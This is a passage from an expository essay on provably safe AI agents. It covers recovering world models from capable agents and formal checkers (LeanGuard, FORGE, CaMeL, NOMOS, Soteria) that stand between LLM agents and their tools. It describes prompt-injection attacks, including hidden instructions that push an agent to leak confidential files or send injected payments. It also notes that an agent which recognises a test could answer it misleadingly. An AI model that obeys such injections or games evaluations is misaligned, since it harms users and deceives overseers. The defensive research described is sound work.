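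The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. To find P, the researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve trying a in s 100 times, but one requires reaching s′ at most k times and the other requires reaching it more than k times. The agent commits to one goal with its first move. If P is 0.3, a competent agent chooses "more than" when k is 10 and "at most" when k is 50. As k increases, the agent switches near 30, so the researcher can estimate P without looking at the agent's weights.

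Let n be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that on every goal of that length or shorter it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.3, the error is at most 0.069. Since P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, the error is at most 0.075 for any P. The bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no such bound exists for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature well without predicting anything.

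Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell for longer goals, as the theorem predicts.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a requirement that it do well on average. It also allows the agent to act randomly. As a result, the theorem limits only the average error. The experiment's environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, so an average error of 0.01 would allow 20 of them to be completely wrong. Longer goals can't reduce the limit on the average error below the agent's average shortfall.

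Most real agents see only part of their environment. Nayebi proves that to do well in that case, an agent must remember any past observations that change the best bet, but different hidden dynamics can produce the same behaviour. A yes-or-no bet also reveals little about risk, because an agent that bets against an accident may put the accident's probability at 1% or at 40%. To recover the probability, the researcher has to ask the agent to choose between the outcome and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 0.005, the typical error is at most about 0.11.

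*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA funded, also extends the original theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of the environment. The extended theorem requires agents to succeed on far fewer goals. As Nayebi notes, however, these goals still refer to the true states, so whoever sets them has to know what the states are.

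### Could an agent supply the nominal model?

Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them for safety. Their bound suits this purpose because it limits the error of every transition instead of the average. But errors of the size in the example would compound quickly. Suppose each action can lead to four next states. Errors of 0.075 in all four probabilities can move a total of 0.15 to the wrong states. If the model predicts that a plan will certainly stay safe for ten steps, the real probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

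Rare accidents are a bigger problem. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand tries, the same n and δ allow an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so the recovered model could assign the accident a probability of zero. Reducing the permitted error to half the true probability would require an agent that can handle goals with about 8,900 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may never need to learn such rare transitions.

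The bound also depends on δ, which compares the agent with the best possible one. Calculating how well the best agent would do on these bets requires the probabilities the researcher is trying to find. The researcher could run the 100 tries and see how often the agent wins, but those tries would measure P directly. The method therefore saves work only if the researcher has other grounds for trusting the agent's competence. An agent that recognised the questions as a test could also answer them misleadingly. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that the agent does well on them.

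Even perfect transition probabilities aren't enough to answer every question about harm. Suppose patients have a 50% chance of getting worse whether or not they receive a treatment. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may help half the patients and hurt the other half. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities alone aren't enough to distinguish such cases in general, so a specification that forbids making any individual worse off needs further assumptions.

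The theorems also assume part of what physics supplied. Richens and colleagues start with a known list of states and probabilities that never change, and neither is available on a city street. A model recovered from an agent would be safer in the role that Aswani and colleagues gave their learned model. In that role, it helps choose the best plan, while a cruder model with a known error bound decides which plans are allowed.

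## Can software agents be built around verifiable rules?

An agent that works only through software acts in an environment that is easier to specify than a city street. A payment system, for example, has a list of accounts, a fixed set of operations, and exact rules for what each operation does to a balance. Programmers can therefore prove that an agent never pays out more than a set limit, whatever the language model inside it does, but they can't prove in the same way that a payment was wise or that a message was honest.

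Such an agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "refund £40 of gift 812". Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user.

### A checker between the agent and its tools

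One remedy, similar to the safety filters for machines, is to have ordinary code inspect every call the agent proposes and block those that break a rule. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In a rule for payments, for example, the trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. This rule depends on an accurate list of family members. When the user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, the payment goes through if Bob is listed as the user's son, but the agent pauses if he is a new colleague who isn't on the list.

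On a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their checker in the proof language Lean and proved that it applies its policy correctly. It allows a call only if

- at least one permit covers it
- every requirement that applies to it holds
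- no prohibition applies to it
- no part of the check returned an error

The last condition prevents missing data from counting as permission. Rules can also refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it. The theorem guarantees that any call the checker allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning, for every policy in this language and every history of calls. Lean checks the proof once, when the programmer builds the policy, so nothing has to be proved while the agent runs.

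The theorem doesn't show that the policy is sensible. It also assumes that the surrounding software sends every call that matters through the checker and gives the checker true facts. Neither assumption is safe to take for granted. An August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were not isolated from one another.

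### Tracking where data came from

Whether a call is safe often depends on what the agent read beforehand. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, records which messages and results could have influenced each action. Its rules can then follow the chain backward:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
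- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Block any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both, so FORGE blocks it without having to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack.

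FORGE assumes that everything a language model has read may influence everything it writes afterwards. This caution also blocks harmless actions, as a large error set W does for the scooter. The guarantee fails if the record omits an influence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise holds that rules about an agent's history require trustworthy records of origin.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model with no tools reads emails and documents and returns values, such as a client's name. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.

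A hidden instruction can change a value but can't add a step to the program. A false value could still send money to the wrong account, so policies check the labels before each call. One policy blocks a password change unless the new password came from the user. Other researchers have extended CaMeL to groups of agents (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) and to agents that operate a computer screen (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026).

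Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it can catch omissions, which a call-by-call filter tends to miss. A security agent that opens an incident ticket and never resolves it has made no forbidden call, but a *model checker*, software that examines every path through the program, will find the path on which the ticket stays open.

They also ran both systems without attacks on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office work. CaMeL completed 49 and the extension completed 51. The restrictions in both systems blocked the same 17 legitimate tasks.

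### Turning a written policy into rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, which has to be translated into formal rules before software can be verified against them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model do this and then checked the results. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A theorem prover could correctly verify that the software enforces this rule, even though the rule would prevent the agent from ever helping anyone.

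NOMOS found such faults by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for an airline remained. Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules on records of an unguarded agent's work. On a development task, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls in successful runs.

Even a rule that works can permit the wrong payment. For a bank, NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. This rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

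*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines formal rules with planning. The agent writes a plan, and a verifier checks every path through it before the agent uses any tool. A monitor then checks each tool call, because the agent may depart from the plan. With one model on airline tasks, verifying the plans alone reduced violations from 13 to 10, and the monitor was needed to bring them to zero. The proof about the plans assumes that each tool behaves as described.

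### Violations prevented and tasks completed

The table compares agents without and with each system. "Tasks completed" refers to legitimate tasks without an attack.

| System and test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% | Not given |
| LeanGuard with read-only access, direct attacks | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% | Not given |
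| FORGE, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 seconds per run |
| FORGE, airline | Not given | 74.7% → 81.5% | $0.257 → $0.266 per task |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | Microseconds per check |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 11 violations → 0 | 64% → 88% | $0.318 → $0.796 per task |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 34 violations → 0 | 30.2% → 18.6% | $0.972 → $0.431 per task |

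The zero violation counts for LeanGuard and Soteria are less impressive than they look, because the software blocks whatever the formal policy forbids and the researchers counted violations of that same policy. He et al. also corrected and added rules while auditing their results.

For a more independent measure, Sankar and colleagues asked another language model whether the agent's calls broke the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs in which LeanGuard explained its refusals to the agent. Some of the flags in the LeanGuard runs were mistakes, but in other flagged runs the agent had broken requirements that the formal policy left out.

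Checking can increase the number of completed tasks, because an agent that learns why a call failed can try a permitted one. It reduces the number when legitimate tasks need actions that the rules forbid. LeanGuard's read-only agents failed most tasks that required a change. Telecom tasks rarely needed changes, and their success rate stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

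A checker for tool calls also can't stop an attack when the harm comes from what the agent tells the user. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### Programs as world models

These checkers can rule out a call, but they don't predict what a permitted call will lead to. For that, an agent needs a world model, one of the three components of Guaranteed Safe AI. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, contrasts language models that predict the next state directly with language models that write a program to compute it. The program's transitions are deterministic, and people can inspect and test them. WorldCoder, as *Code World Model* (2026) describes it, writes such a program in Python and improves it by interacting with the environment. (The similarly named *CWM* (2025) presents a language model trained to predict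 how programs run.)

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared planning with a generated program to planning with a language model's predictions in a small experiment. The planner that used the program looked three steps ahead, took 0.03 seconds and scored 7.5, which matched planning with the true environment. The planner that used the language model looked only two steps ahead, took 86 seconds and scored zero, while random actions scored 3.8. The software couldn't read some of the model's replies, so the zero wasn't due only to wrong predictions.

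One large program is hard to write for a complicated world. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small ones instead, each describing one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Every program i gives each possible next state a probability p_i, and the model combines them:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

The weights θ are learned from data. Suppose there are two possible next states, A and B. One program has weight 2 and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another has weight 1 and gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Raising each probability to its program's weight and multiplying the results for each state gives 0.162 for A and 0.008 for B, so the model gives A a probability of about 95%.

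Because the method adds noise to every program's prediction, the product of these predictions never rules out any state completely. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore add hard constraints that set the probability of some states to zero. But these constraints are also learned, so they could exclude states that can occur.

They tested the model on two Atari games after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent was the only one to collect the key. A standard reinforcement learning method failed even after 20 million steps. In Pong, their agent lost by about 12 points, while the standard method won by 17 after 20 million steps. They had to adapt the object detection software to each game by hand.

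In a design for text environments, a language model covers what the rules leave out. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, give each candidate next state i a score:

score_i = p_i × exp(γE_i)

Here p_i is the language model's probability, E_i is the weighted sum of the outputs of a set of Python rules, and γ grows with the gap between the candidates' log-probabilities. On a simulated shopping site, a small trained language model predicted 45.9% of the next states correctly, the rules alone 91.5%, and the two together 92.2%.

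However, a rule in this design is only a penalty. Suppose the language model gives an impossible state a probability of 0.99 and the true state 0.01, which makes γ about 5.6. A rule with a verdict of −1 and a weight of 1 reduces the impossible state's score to 0.004, and the true state wins. With a weight of 0.5, the impossible state still scores 0.06 and wins.

If a system needs a guarantee, its program and its learned component should predict different variables. *Code World Model* does something like this, using code to determine what happens in a virtual world and a learned video model to determine how it looks. Similarly, a program could compute a bank balance exactly while a language model predicts whether the customer will complain. A wrong prediction about the customer then can't change the balance.

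The program itself can still be wrong. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), programs written by three language models treated the fingertip of a two-link robot arm as a point that moves freely, ignoring the joints that hold it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) warns that a generated model can run without contradictions and still leave out a relevant person or action.

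### An agent that handles donor records

Suppose a charity lets an agent look up donors, record and refund gifts, merge duplicate records, and send letters. Let G be the size of a gift and R the total refunded so far. The payment software carries out a refund of amount a only if

a > 0 and R + a ≤ G

After the refund, the total is exactly R + a, so it still doesn't exceed G. Since R starts at zero, refunds can never exceed the gift. The condition R ≤ G defines an invariant set, as in the scooter proof, but here there is no residual. If the charity has already refunded £150 of a £200 gift, the agent can refund at most £50 more, even if an attacker wrote everything the model has read.

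The proof requires the check and the update to happen as one step. If two copies of the agent each request £40 at the same moment, both may read a total of £150 and pass the check, and the charity will have refunded £230. To prevent this, LeanGuard records an approved call before the tool runs and keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown. A limit on each payment wouldn't be enough, because 100 payments of £50 add up to £5,000.

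Letters from donors are untrusted text, so the charity can have a quarantined model read each one and return only "thanks", "refund", "change of address" or "other". A malicious letter can then cause the wrong label, but it can't insert an account number. This restriction resembles the limit on a learned correction to the scooter's torque. The interface still can't verify that the donor wrote the letter.

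| Task | What the interface can guarantee | What depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a gift | The total never exceeds the gift, and the money returns to the original card | Whether the charity should agree to the refund |
| Spend a restricted gift | Money in the library fund pays only for approved budget lines | Whether "for the children's reading" meant the library fund |
| Merge two records | A member of staff confirmed this exact merge | Whether both records belong to the same Jane Smith |
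| Send a thank-you letter | It goes to the address on file, with consent, and states the recorded amount | Whether "your gift fed 40 children" is true |

The charity can move some questions into the middle column. Once someone has assigned a gift to the library fund, software can enforce the restriction exactly, but a person or a model first has to interpret the donor's words. Confirmation also depends on human judgment. LeanGuard accepts each confirmation only once and only for the exact call, but a confirmation is still valid if the staff member clicked without reading.

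A bound on the error in the scooter's approximate equations limited how far the scooter could tilt. The charity's refund rule is exact, but no comparable bound exists on how a letter affects its reader. A slope limit would require similar letters to have similar effects, yet "we will now share your details" and "we will not share your details" differ by a single character. The charity could restrict the agent to approved templates and let software fill in the names and amounts. Staff could then check every sentence in advance, but the agent could no longer answer a donor's unusual question.
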